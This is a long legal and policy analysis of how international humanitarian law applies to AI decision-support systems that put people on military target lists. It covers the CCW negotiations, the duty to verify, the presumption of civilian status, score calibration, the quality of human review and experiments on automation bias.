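Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American military lawyers, argued in 2013 that existing law could accommodate autonomous weapons without a general ban. Perhaps the fullest recent defence of this position is Kevin Jon Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Heller, an international lawyer, contends that critics compare machines with an idealised human who is calm, compassionate and careful. Research on decisions under stress shows instead that soldiers are afraid, tired and angry, that they see what they expect to see, and that some of them want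 revenge. Some governments reason similarly. Russia told a UN meeting in September 2026 that it already saw big advantages in autonomous weapons from the standpoint of international humanitarian law, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations as *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

One reply is that calm can also be dangerous. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz point out that much of the worst killing in history was orderly and unemotional, and argue that systems which process people as data points make such killing easier. A frightened soldier may shoot the wrong man, but he may also refuse to shoot. Replacing him with software removes that chance of refusal, and the staff around it may lose the habit of asking whether they should refuse.

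Another reply is that a program with a lower error rate can still cause more wrongful deaths if it leads the army to attack more people. If the program in the example is so fast that the army attacks 5,000 people instead of 1,000, an error rate of 8% means 400 wrongful deaths, compared with 150 with the slower analysts. Defenders of the results-based view can respond by counting total harm as well as the error rate, but they then have to predict how armies will act when targets are easy to generate, which is much harder than testing a classifier.

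The comparison also requires reliable error rates, which an army cannot get from labels that repeat its own analysts' mistakes. As a result, nobody has yet publicly shown that software can infer membership of armed groups better than people can, as the argument requires, though this does not refute the principle.

The legal objection is that an attack's lawfulness under IHL depends on what the attacker should have expected and did to find out, not on the results. A commander who reasonably expects no civilian deaths does not violate the rule on proportionality if the attack kills a family hiding in the cellar, and one who expects a massacre violates it even if the bomb fails to explode. Defenders of the results-based view can accept this and argue that a reasonable commander chooses the most reliable method of identification available, so she should use a program if that is the most reliable.

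This restatement brings the two sides quite close, since Lewis and Sweeney also allow a commander to rely on AI and accept that she may sometimes have to. They would still disagree about a program that classifies people accurately even though nobody with authority to act for the State ever asked whether it would. On the results-based view, attacks on the right people are lawful. Lewis and Sweeney would say that the State was lucky but still breached its obligations.

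Their answer is better for duties that require effort or evaluation, such as taking precautions and weighing proportionality, because an attacker who avoids harm by luck has not taken precautions. The results-based answer fits the text more easily for the bare prohibition on attacking civilians. Neither side has shown that the law requires a separate human judgement about each person.

### What States have agreed

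States could settle the matter by agreeing on a rule. Their main forum has been a Group of Governmental Experts under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019, the treaty's parties endorsed guiding principles, one of which is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Another is that interaction between people and machines may take various forms and occur at various stages of a weapon's life. A State could cite this principle to support a general judgement made months before an attack.

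From 2024 to 2026, the group spent 30 days of formal meetings on elements of a possible agreement, which it adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to a summary by the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, in the United Nations transcript, the elements include a description of the weapons concerned, prohibitions and regulations based on IHL, measures to reduce risks, and provisions on accountability. They require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law and specify how people are to exercise them. They also require that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances, which resembles Lewis's second precondition.

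This is the closest that States have come to a collective statement that human judgement is necessary. Its force depends on how they read the link between human judgement and compliance. If human judgement is always necessary for compliance, the elements support Lewis and Sweeney. If it is necessary only when compliance would otherwise fail, a State with very accurate software may think it need do nothing more to satisfy the elements. At the same meeting, Russia said that States should decide for themselves the forms and methods of human control, and that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions.

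Human Rights Watch (2026) urged States to adopt the draft as it stood before the final week, or a stronger one, and singled out a paragraph on the human role to keep. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

Most governments want to turn the elements into a treaty. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly called on the Convention's parties to complete them "with a view to future negotiations". By August 2026, more than 70 States had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for binding rules. In October, 163 States in a General Assembly committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations.

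The Convention's review conference in Geneva that November nevertheless did not authorise treaty negotiations. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. The Convention's parties decide by consensus, so a few objections were enough to block treaty negotiations. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relays *The Guardian*, describes Russia as obstructing stricter limits and says the United States did not support binding rules either. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity.

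### Whether the texts cover decision support

Even a binding treaty on these lines might not cover the software that puts people on target lists. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft from December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The group kept revising the text until September 2026, so the wording it adopted may differ. But Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) similarly describes the weapons under negotiation as ones that select and attack targets without anyone having to approve the strike. A program that proposes a name to an officer, who approves it and sends an aircraft, falls outside both descriptions.

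Other international texts deal with military AI in general and so cover decision support. The United States launched a Political Declaration in 2023, which 52 States had endorsed by November 2024. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain in December 2024. Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced further declarations, including a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, the United States and China declined to join the declaration. None of these texts is binding, and neither are the guiding principles or the expert group's elements.

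| Text | What it says about people | Does it cover decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles (2019) | Humans keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons | Only as part of an autonomous weapon system |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Military AI stays under a responsible human chain of command | Yes |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action (2024) | Appropriate human involvement, including judgement and control over the use of force | Yes |
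| General Assembly resolution on military AI (2024) | Existing international law applies throughout the life of a system | Yes |
| Expert group's elements (2026) | Control and human judgement to ensure compliance | Probably not, if a person approves each target |

The texts that cover decision support are the least specific about what a person has to do. "Appropriate" involvement could mean studying each man on a list for an hour or holding a single meeting about the cut-off.

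If the requirements in the more specific text became binding only for autonomous weapons, a State could avoid them by having an officer approve each name before it goes from the software to the aircraft. Unless the treaty also specified what approval must involve, the officer could spend as little as two seconds on each name.

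## What the duty to verify requires before an attack

Of the rules on attack, the duty to verify comes closest to requiring someone to consider a particular person's status. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the targets are military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects, and that nothing else in the Protocol protects them. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) considers the rule likely to be customary law. If so, it would also bind States that are not party to the Protocol and apply in wars with armed groups.

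An army can breach the duty to verify even if it attacks only fighters, for instance when an officer has an hour to check a name but approves it without any inquiry.

### Who has to verify

"Those who plan or decide" can include several people, such as the intelligence officer who prepares a strike and the colonel who approves it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac 2021) describes two positions on who must make the legal judgements when an army uses an autonomous weapon. Under the first, a single commander makes them, as the person best placed to assess the circumstances. Under the second, everyone in the chain of command who contributes to the targeting shares them. The second is closer to how armies already work, but its critics fear that sharing responsibility leaves nobody fully responsible. Its defenders reply that this causes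 no problem if everyone knows who decides what.

It is harder to say whether engineers have a duty to verify. Articles of War's *A Commentary on the Amendments* (2023), a post on the Lieber Institute's legal forum, discusses automatic defences against very fast threats, such as hypersonic missiles. It tentatively suggests that the people who procure, test, develop and install these defences share the duty to decide in good faith. It also accepts that the determination that something is a military objective may be "human or otherwise", as long as it can properly be made. So at least some lawyers think a machine may make this determination if people have prepared it well. But an incoming missile is a much easier case than a person on a target list, because civilians don't resemble missiles.

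Article 57 probably does not apply to an engineer who left the company years before the war, because he neither planned nor decided upon any attack. A commander who uses his software does decide upon attacks, and her duty includes finding out how well it works.

### What they have to verify

An attacker can be wrong about what a target is or about which target he is looking at. In 1999, NATO bombed the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade because it had mistaken the embassy for another building. A more careful assessment of the building it meant to hit would not have protected the people in the embassy. Wolf therefore argues that the duty to verify covers both kinds of mistake.

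A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal took a similar view. It wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence about possible targets, and must direct her forces to use the available technical means to identify them. This helps a State that wants to use software, because it describes verification as the work of an organisation with equipment and does not require the commander to examine every target herself.

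But someone still has to evaluate the intelligence. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* argues that a reasonable decision requires evaluating the evidence fairly, including the quality of the sources, data and methods behind an assessment. A commander who sees only the word "fighter" cannot evaluate any of these, so she needs a good reason to think that someone else has done so.

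What an army has to verify also depends on its definition of a fighter. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, believe that an army may attack any member of an organised armed group except medical and religious personnel. The ICRC's test requires an army to verify a person's function in the group, but an army that shares Schmitt and Schauss's view does not have to do so.

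### What is feasible

The usual definition of "feasible", which the United Kingdom stated when it ratified the Protocol, is "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf interprets this to mean that a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, such as delay, the need for extra staff or the escape of fighters.

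Suppose a new check would halve the number of civilians on a list of 1,000 targets. It would spare 100 people if the list contained 200 civilians, but only 5 if it contained 10, and the army could then more easily argue that the delay was not justified. This comparison is useful for judging burdensome precautions, but it does not quite match the definition, because a check that takes one minute is practicable even if it spares very few people. Wolf adds that he does not mean the balancing test used for proportionality.

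Software can make precautions more feasible. If it can search a month of drone footage for one man in a few seconds, an army can no longer say that such a search would take too long. Geairon similarly argues in *Deciding under algorithms* that AI tools raise the legal standard of diligence for attacks on civilian infrastructure.

Armies can also use software as an excuse for not checking targets, because it produces more names than their staff can check. An army that says it cannot spend an hour on each of 30,000 people is short of time because it made such a long list. An analyst choosing which men to bomb in their sleep tonight can usually choose fewer, whereas a patrol under fire has to decide in seconds. If a long list made checking infeasible, the duty to verify would be weakest for the armies with the fastest software.

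### Cases of doubt

If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires the attacker to treat him as one. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. In the phone-record case, these presumptions would cover both the man and the house where he is sleeping.

Schmitt and Schauss reject a literal reading of Article 50(1) as contrary to what States have always done. That reading would forbid nearly every attack on someone without a uniform, because some doubt almost always remains. The drafters did not explain how much doubt triggers the presumption, and they rejected proposals to specify when it ends, for instance when a person is about to commit a hostile act. The United Kingdom takes the rule to apply only if the doubt is substantial.

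Lawyers use several phrases when discussing how certain an attacker must be. *Reasonable belief* means that a sensible person with the same information could have thought the target was a fighter. *Reasonable certainty* sounds stricter, and American rules of engagement have used it to define "positive identification" of a target. The *reasonable commander* is a competent officer in the same circumstances, whose judgement is the standard. This phrase does not specify how certain that officer must be.

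Schmitt and Schauss give the example of an armed man walking towards an insurgent base camp. He may be an insurgent, or he may carry a weapon because the area is lawless. A commander might reasonably believe that he is an insurgent, but she could hardly be certain until he did something else, such as relieving a guard at the gate. In cases like his, it therefore matters whether the required standard is belief or certainty, and no treaty specifies which.

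### The change in the American manual

Until 2023, the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. It argued that such a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and could encourage defenders to mix with civilians. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) reports that the department reversed this position in July 2023. Commanders must now presume that people are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are lawful targets.

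Those deciding on an attack may still proceed despite some doubt if they decide in good faith and take feasible precautions. Good faith means "an honest and genuine belief" that the target is lawful. The manual sets no fixed standard of proof. What is reasonable depends on the time available, the danger of a mistake to civilians, the danger to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. The manual forbids attacks based on mere speculation, so a person cannot be attacked merely for being a man of military age.

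Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts objected to the reversal in Articles of War's *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer* (2023). The Protocol's rule applies only when doubt arises, but they read the new text as instructing soldiers to start by regarding everyone around them as a civilian. They also questioned whether the presumption was customary law. Others think it is, including Adil Haque, who calls the doubt rule "widely accepted" in aquotation in Articles of War's *Redefining Doubt*.

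Some critics complained that the new text does not say what overcomes the presumption. *What's In a Presumption?*, published in Articles of War, asks whether a commander breaks the law if her belief is honest but unreasonable. The manual seems to base the standard on what she believes, but its ban on speculation implies that she needs some objective justification. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, also found the changes significant but confusing to implement.

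This ambiguity matters for software because a score of 55 out of 100 might weakly "indicate" that a man is a fighter. If an honest belief were enough, an officer who sincerely trusted the software would satisfy the manual however often the software was wrong. The requirement of reasonableness should prevent this, but only if it means that the officer needs grounds for trusting the score. The manual also still counts civilians as direct participants if they "effectively and substantially contribute" to an enemy's ability to fight, a definition critics consider far too broad. A wider category of lawful targets makes the presumption easier for an army to rebut.

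### What a score contributes

Suppose software reports that a man is 90% likely to be a fighter. This number is the model's *confidence*, which it calculates from the data about him. The model is well *calibrated* if about 900 of every 1,000 people given this number are fighters. The army has to measure calibration where it will use the software, because nobody can tell from the number alone whether the model is well calibrated.

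An example from Charles Trumbull, a former US State Department lawyer, shows why the place matters. In Articles of War's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), he imagines a drone that searches for enemy armoured vehicles. It correctly recognises 99% of them, but it also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If it encounters 20 armoured vehicles and 10 school buses, it will attack about 20 of the former and one of the latter. If it encounters 20 armoured vehicles and 200 school buses, it will attack about 20 of each. Its manufacturer could truthfully advertise the same 99% in both places. (The invented region's software had the same problem, since it found 90% of the members but only 61% of its flags were right.)

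Even a score that is well calibrated for the place where it is used does not settle one person's status. Suppose 1,000 people receive a score of 90, and 900 of them are fighters. Ninety of the 1,000 are rescue workers, who speak to all sorts of people in emergencies, and only 10 of those 90 are fighters. A rescue worker in this group is therefore about 11% likely to be a fighter, while anyone else in it is about 98% likely to be one. The score is correct for the group as a whole, but an officer who checked each person's occupation would reach a very different conclusion about the rescue workers.

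The legal standard concerns the particular man, given what the attacker knows or could feasibly find out about him. A score is part of that information. It can be a good reason to investigate him, and together with independent evidence, such as footage of him at an ambush, it may justify an attack. A score alone will rarely justify a planned attack on a person, because usually some feasible check has not been made. Geairon warns that scores and probabilities can create an illusion of control and objectivity, which makes it easier to forget such a check.

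### Whether a percentage could settle doubt

Many lawyers refuse to set a percentage of certainty that an attacker must reach before an attack. Schmitt and Schauss use formulas only to show how the relevant considerations depend on one another, and they warn against treating targeting as a calculation. They argue that a single threshold would neither reflect how armies choose targets nor properly balance military necessity against humanity. The Articles of War commentary adds that standards of proof come from litigation and are poorly suited to targeting.

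They mainly argue that the certainty required before an attack depends on the situation. If someone is shooting at a patrol from one of two windows, a soldier may have to act on weak evidence about which one. Equally weak evidence would not justify bombing a man in his bed, since the army could watch him for another week.

The weakness of this flexible approach is that it can lower the standard of evidence for valuable targets. If the expected military advantage counts, an army could attack a supposed senior commander on weaker evidence than it would need for a supposed foot soldier. A commander's importance may explain why an army would accept a greater risk of error, but it does not make it more likely that this particular man is the commander, and whoever is in the house bears that risk.

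A fixed percentage would cause different problems. Under a rule that 95% is enough, an army that attacked 20,000 people, each 95% likely to be a fighter, would expect to attack 1,000 civilians and could claim that it had no legal doubt about any of them. The rule would also let the army skip checks that it could still make. An officer who could raise a 95% probability to 99% with one phone call has not done everything feasible if he does not make the call.

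Still, refusing to name a number leaves a practical problem. In *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*, published in Articles of War, a former military lawyer writes that it would be unthinkable to tell a commander to presume civilian status in case of doubt without being able to say how much certainty overcomes the presumption. Software also needs a cut-off, and if lawyers decline to discuss it, an engineer or an intelligence officer will choose one without them.

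A percentage would be easier to defend as a minimum requirement for an attack than as enough to justify one. An army could decide, for example, never to plan an attack on someone who, on its best evidence, is more likely to be a civilian than a fighter. Meeting that minimum would not show that the remaining doubt was low enough to attack, so the staff would still have to make the feasible checks and consider whatever else they knew about the person.

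### Precautions at each stage

Most discussion of precautions in using decision-support systems has focused on the person who approves their output. Wolf looks for precautions that do not depend on that person. He uses reports about Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" as illustrations, without claiming that they are accurate, and divides the targeting process into stages at which the army could reduce the risk of attacking a civilian by mistake.

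| Stage | What the army decides | Possible precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Which classes of people it may lawfully attack | The same as without software |
| Choice of method | Whether people, or people with software, will classify individuals | Choose the method that wrongly flags fewer civilians |
| Choice of features | Which measurements and what cut-off mark someone as a target | Measure the errors; find a better combination of features; raise the cut-off; add a feature that staff check themselves |
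| Classification | Whether this person belongs to the class | Correct faults in the software; choose and train staff well and give them time |
| Identification and location | Whether the man in this house is the man on the list | Require a closer facial match; use more reliable signs of where he is |

Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage, because an error at any of them can put a civilian on the list or cause the wrong house to be bombed. He assigns the choice of method to the State, and expects a commander to weigh the cut-off and the operator to catch the software's mistakes. An army can therefore breach the duty before the software produces any names, for instance by never measuring how often the software's features are wrong. An operator's later approval of each name would not excuse that breach.

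The stages also show the limits of what an operator can do. The operator may look at some of the data and ask whether the result seems plausible, or check something the software did not consider. The reported check that a target was male is a weak precaution of the second kind.

Some of these precautions are optional if they are too burdensome. But Wolf notes that using a method with an extremely high error rate that the operators do not correct may amount to an indiscriminate attack. In that case, the army could not defend the method by saying a better one would have been slow.

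Wolf uses "rate of false positives" for two quantities. He defines it as the share of non-targets whom a system flags as targets, but in several examples he gives the share of flags that are wrong. The two can differ greatly, as in the school bus example, so a commander who asks for the error rate should ask for both.

### Approving a class in advance

Armies already approve targets by class. A commander may declare an armed group hostile, and her soldiers may then attack anyone they positively identify as a member. A soldier still decides whether a particular person is a member. With an autonomous weapon, or a target list that nobody examines, a machine makes that decision by applying criteria that people approved earlier.

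According to Boulanin and colleagues, States and experts disagree about whether a human-machine system can lawfully decide a person's status without human assessment, much as they disagree about human judgement in general. Some require only that the machine can reliably apply the commander's criteria in the circumstances, while others insist that people make the necessary judgements themselves. Both sides expect the user to foresee whether the weapon could have unlawful effects.

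The answer may depend on the target. Suppose the captain of a frigate authorises a missile to attack any ship with the radar signature of a certain enemy destroyer in a small area of open sea during the next 30 minutes. A destroyer is a military objective by nature, and fishing boats do not look like one on radar. The navy can test the missile against recordings of known ships. The captain must also make sure that no neutral country has a ship of the same design in the area, since radar does not show a ship's flag. After that, she would learn little more about the individual destroyer's status by looking at it.

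Suppose a colonel authorises attacks on anyone who often changes phones and addresses and speaks to known fighters. These traits are much weaker proxies than a uniform or a radar signature, because displaced civilians share some of them and the colonel cannot measure how many do. A man who meets the criteria may also have left the armed group last month. The colonel therefore gives her general approval without knowing most of what she would want to know about him.

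Some States accept location, age, gender or behaviour as indicators of status. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that IHL does not expressly forbid using these indicators, but that they are arguably not enough on their own.

Approving the criteria in advance has advantages. Lawyers and engineers can spend weeks on the criteria and test them, whereas a soldier at a checkpoint has seconds and may be terrified. The approval also leaves a record that others can examine later, and it can make a weapon more selective than artillery fire at a whole area.

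The best argument against relying on criteria alone is that the duty requires an army to do "everything feasible" to verify a target. If a further look at the individual is feasible and likely to reveal mistakes, an army that omits it has not met that standard, however good the criteria are. A further look is nearly always possible when the target is a name on an officer's screen, but it may be impossible for a missile over open sea that is out of radio contact. An army cannot escape the duty by choosing a weapon that nobody can contact, because the duty also applies to its choice of method.

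This argument supports a separate assessment of most people on a target list, but it does not show that the assessor must always be human. If a second program using independent evidence found more mistakes than any officer could, Article 57 would require the army to use it where feasible. Article 57 would also require an officer's check if he found mistakes that the program missed. If his check demonstrably added nothing, the duty to verify would give no reason to keep it, and the case for keeping it would have to rest on cognitive agency or dignity.

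American doctrine may be moving towards making more decisions in advance. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, an April 2026 revision describes systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

### Changed circumstances and surrender

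A correct classification can become wrong before the attack. In 2026, an American strike hit a primary school in southern Iran and reportedly killed more than 150 civilians, mostly children, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026). Unnamed defence officials quoted in RecentlyHeard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* said that Iran's military had once occupied the building. The US government had intelligence that the building had become a school, but the strike's planners never received it.

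If this account is right, the attacking side failed to verify the target, because somebody on that side already had the decisive fact. The American manual's examples of feasible precautions include reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals and whenever new information warrants it. Software could help by alerting planners when a building's use seems to change. It could also make the problem worse if it kept producing targets from an old database and everyone assumed the entries were current.

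Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection. A pilot who sees children in a playground can easily apply this rule, but it is much harder to apply when nobody is watching the weapon, because nothing can become apparent to the commander. She can reduce this problem by giving the weapon a short time limit, keeping a communication link or programming it to stop when it detects certain signs.

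Surrender is particularly hard to verify. A warship traditionally surrenders by lowering its flag, which a radar-guided missile would not detect. So even with a well-chosen signature, the captain cannot verify that the destroyer is still a lawful target at the moment of impact, although a 30-minute window makes a surrender in between less likely. Wolf mentions in a footnote that a system would need "negative features", signs that exclude someone from attack, for medical personnel and people who are out of action. A target list cannot show a recent wound, so a person or a machine has to look for these signs during the attack.

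### How much can count as one attack

The duty to verify applies to each attack, so how often a commander must verify depends on how much one attack can include. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" without limiting their length or area. A barrage of 50 shells at one position is presumably a single attack, and nobody expects the gunners to verify the target again before each shell.

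Trumbull's post also gives the example of a weapon that searches 100 square miles for enemy tanks for 24 hours. If the whole mission is one attack, the commander can make her legal assessment once, when she launches the weapon. If every strike is a separate attack, she must have considered each one in some way, although she does not know where or when it will happen.

States that favour the broader reading can point out that several of them declared, on joining the Protocol, that they would assess military advantage for an attack as a whole and not for its isolated parts. But those declarations concern proportionality and have little bearing on how long a finding about status remains valid. With no limit on the size of an attack, a government could describe a year of strikes on everyone with a certain phone pattern as one attack and verify nothing after the first day. Defining an attack too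 narrowly is unattractive too, since it would forbid using a missile that selects between two destroyers in the same fleet.

A more sensible limit would depend on how long and over how large an area the commander's information remains reliable. The limits the ICRC has proposed on the duration, geographic scope and scale of an autonomous weapon's use would serve this purpose. For the destroyer, a limit of half an hour on the open sea may be narrow enough. In a city where people constantly move between houses, an assessment may be out of date within minutes.

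Trumbull recommends similar limits for the drone that confuses school buses with armoured vehicles. The operator could use it only at night and program it to stay at least 500 feet away from schools, where buses usually park. Night use mainly reduces the number of children who would die in a mistaken attack, since even an empty bus is a civilian object. The distance limit reduces the number of mistakes, but it works only because a commander can find out where the buses are. The colonel with the behavioural profile cannot similarly exclude the civilians who match it, because she does not know who they are.

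## When human review counts as an assessment

If the colonel cannot write criteria that exclude civilians, someone has to find those civilians on the list before an attack. Armies generally say that someone does, but no treaty defines what this review must involve. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover software that recommends targets.

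### From independent judgement to unread approval

Suppose the list includes a taxi driver who speaks by phone to three known members of the armed group every week. In the most demanding form of review, an analyst receives the raw material about him without the score or the word "fighter" and writes down her own conclusion. Her judgement is independent because she records it before she sees the software's result.

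More often, she would see the software's result first and check it against other evidence. She might look for drone footage of the driver, or discover that the three men are regular customers who ring when they need a lift. The label may influence her, but she can still find out it is wrong, because her evidence does not come from the software.

In a weaker review, she uses only what the software shows her. She reads that the driver scored 84 because of his contacts, looks at the contacts on the screen and agrees that they seem suspicious. She might notice a mixed-up phone number this way, but otherwise she is repeating the software's inference. Checking a single detail, such as whether the target is male, is weaker still. The weakest review is approving the entry unread, which critics call *rubber-stamping*.

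*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) also describes a spectrum of ways of working, which leave more room for either the person or the machine. IHL does not specify where on this spectrum an assessment begins. Approving the entry without reading it is clearly not an assessment of the driver, since the analyst would have approved it whatever it said. It would also not satisfy Lewis and Sweeney's requirement of cognitive agency.

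For the cases in between, a reasonable test is whether the reviewer would probably have refused if the available evidence had pointed the other way. An analyst who looks for footage passes this test. One who checks only that the target is male would refuse a woman but approve any man, whatever the other evidence showed. Unlike the approval rates discussed with the SCHUFA judgment, this test distinguishes a careful reviewer who rarely disagrees with very good software from one who never checks it. The test is only one possible reading of the law. A lawyer who thinks approving the criteria is enough would say nobody has to review the driver at all.

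The reviewer also has to ask the right legal question. Under the ICRC's definition, an analyst who spends an hour confirming that the driver belongs to the group has not settled his status without also asking what the driver does for it.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs enough time to learn something about the case. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how, in a perfect world, software would free up time by taking over routine work such as searching for footage. But an army can use the saved hours to review more names, or move the staff elsewhere. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a comparison in which twenty Americans using the Maven system matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed over 2,000 support staff. Twenty people cannot examine as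 many individual cases as 2,000 can, however good their software is. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that judgement becomes increasingly procedural when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them.

More time is of little use without independent information. An analyst who looks at a score for an hour will know little more about the driver than she did after twenty seconds. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines a commander whose aircraft have only minutes of fuel left when an AI highlights a single building on the screen. The commander can accept or reject that building, but the software has already determined which options he will consider. Software can also limit which facts about a person an analyst sees. If the screen shows the driver's calls to three members of the group but leaves out his calls to two hundred other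 customers, he will look like a fighter.

An analyst's habits can also make her less independent. In one of the experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified items with help from a biased AI, and their errors did not decrease after the researchers took the AI away. So hiding the score from an analyst who has worked with the software for a year may not restore her independent judgement.

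She must also understand which mistakes the software tends to make. If she knows only that 61% of its flags are right, she cannot tell which ones to doubt. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of an anti-radiation missile, which generally homes in on the strongest radio source in its search area and cannot distinguish a military transmitter from a civilian one. The missile is predictable, but only someone who knows this limitation will avoid firing it where civilians are transmitting. An analyst who knows that the invented software confuses displaced people with men in hiding can ask whether bombing had forced the driver to move.

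Finally, the reviewer needs authority to refuse. If she has to persuade the officer who wants the target, or if refusals count against her, she may approve names she doubts. As in detention, she already risks more blame for overriding the software than for following it, because a fighter she wrongly removes from the list may attack a patrol, whereas the army may never discover that it killed a civilian.

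An army has no legal reason to discourage officers from refusing to approve targets. International humanitarian law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require anyone to attack all of them, as Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. He worries that a much faster supply of targets will bring armies closer to attacking everyone the law allows. An officer with a daily quota of names to approve would be under the same pressure, and she would also have a reason to overlook her doubts about the legal status of the people named.

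### Two reviews of the same list

In the invented region, the software flagged 36,750 people, of whom 14,250 were not members of the armed group. Suppose one team reviews the list carefully and rejects 50% of the wrong flags and 5% of the right ones. Another team skims the list and rejects 10% of the wrong flags and none of the right ones.

| Review | Names rejected | Wrong flags left | Right flags left | Share of remaining flags that are right |
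|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14,250 | 22,500 | 61% |
| Cursory | 1,425 (4%) | 12,825 | 22,500 | 64% |
| Careful | 8,250 (22%) | 7,125 | 21,375 | 75% |

The cursory team has hardly improved the list. The careful team has removed 7,125 people who should not have been on it, but has also removed 1,125 members of the group. A quarter of the remaining names are still wrong, so an army that attacked everyone on the list would be attacking thousands of people who did not belong to the group. A genuine review therefore does not by itself make a list good enough to act on.

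Reviewing the whole list takes about 204 hours at twenty seconds a name and 6,125 hours at ten minutes a name. A hundred analysts working eight hours a day could finish the longer review in just under eight days. Suppose the cursory team spent twenty seconds on each name, the careful team spent ten minutes, and this explains the whole difference between their results. The careful team then removed 5,700 more non-members by working about 5,900 hours longer, or roughly one extra hour of an analyst's time for each. An army that can choose when to attack would find it hard to argue that spending this hour was not feasible. If the careful team instead did better because it had drone footage, giving the cursory team more time would achieve little.

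### Experiments in which people followed the machine

These rejection rates are invented. Experiments can measure how often real reviewers catch errors. Researchers look for automation bias and its opposite, *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which participants flew a simulated drone mission. They saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol on each marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot's advice was random, but it had warned them only that it could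 make mistakes.

When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the laboratory experiment reversed their answers 58.3% of the time, and the 423 people in an online version did so 67.3% of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the laboratory and from 65.0% to 41.3% online. The online participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, though nobody had shown them evidence of its accuracy.

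Holbrook and his co-authors did not intend the task to model real targeting procedures. Participants could check the robot's advice only against an uncertain memory, because the symbol had disappeared. They resemble an analyst who sees a score and no other evidence.

An older experiment had a similar result. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants used scan results to pick out a terrorist from several people. Nobody chose person C unaided, but 35% did when told that an AI had chosen C. Those who did said they trusted AI and believed it did not make mistakes.

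### Experiments in which people resisted the machine

Military participants have been less trusting. In May 2025, Kahn and her co-authors tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was wrong about half the time.

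In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 3.9% of all rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Counting only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as age, sex and background in AI, Kahn and colleagues estimate the rates at 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

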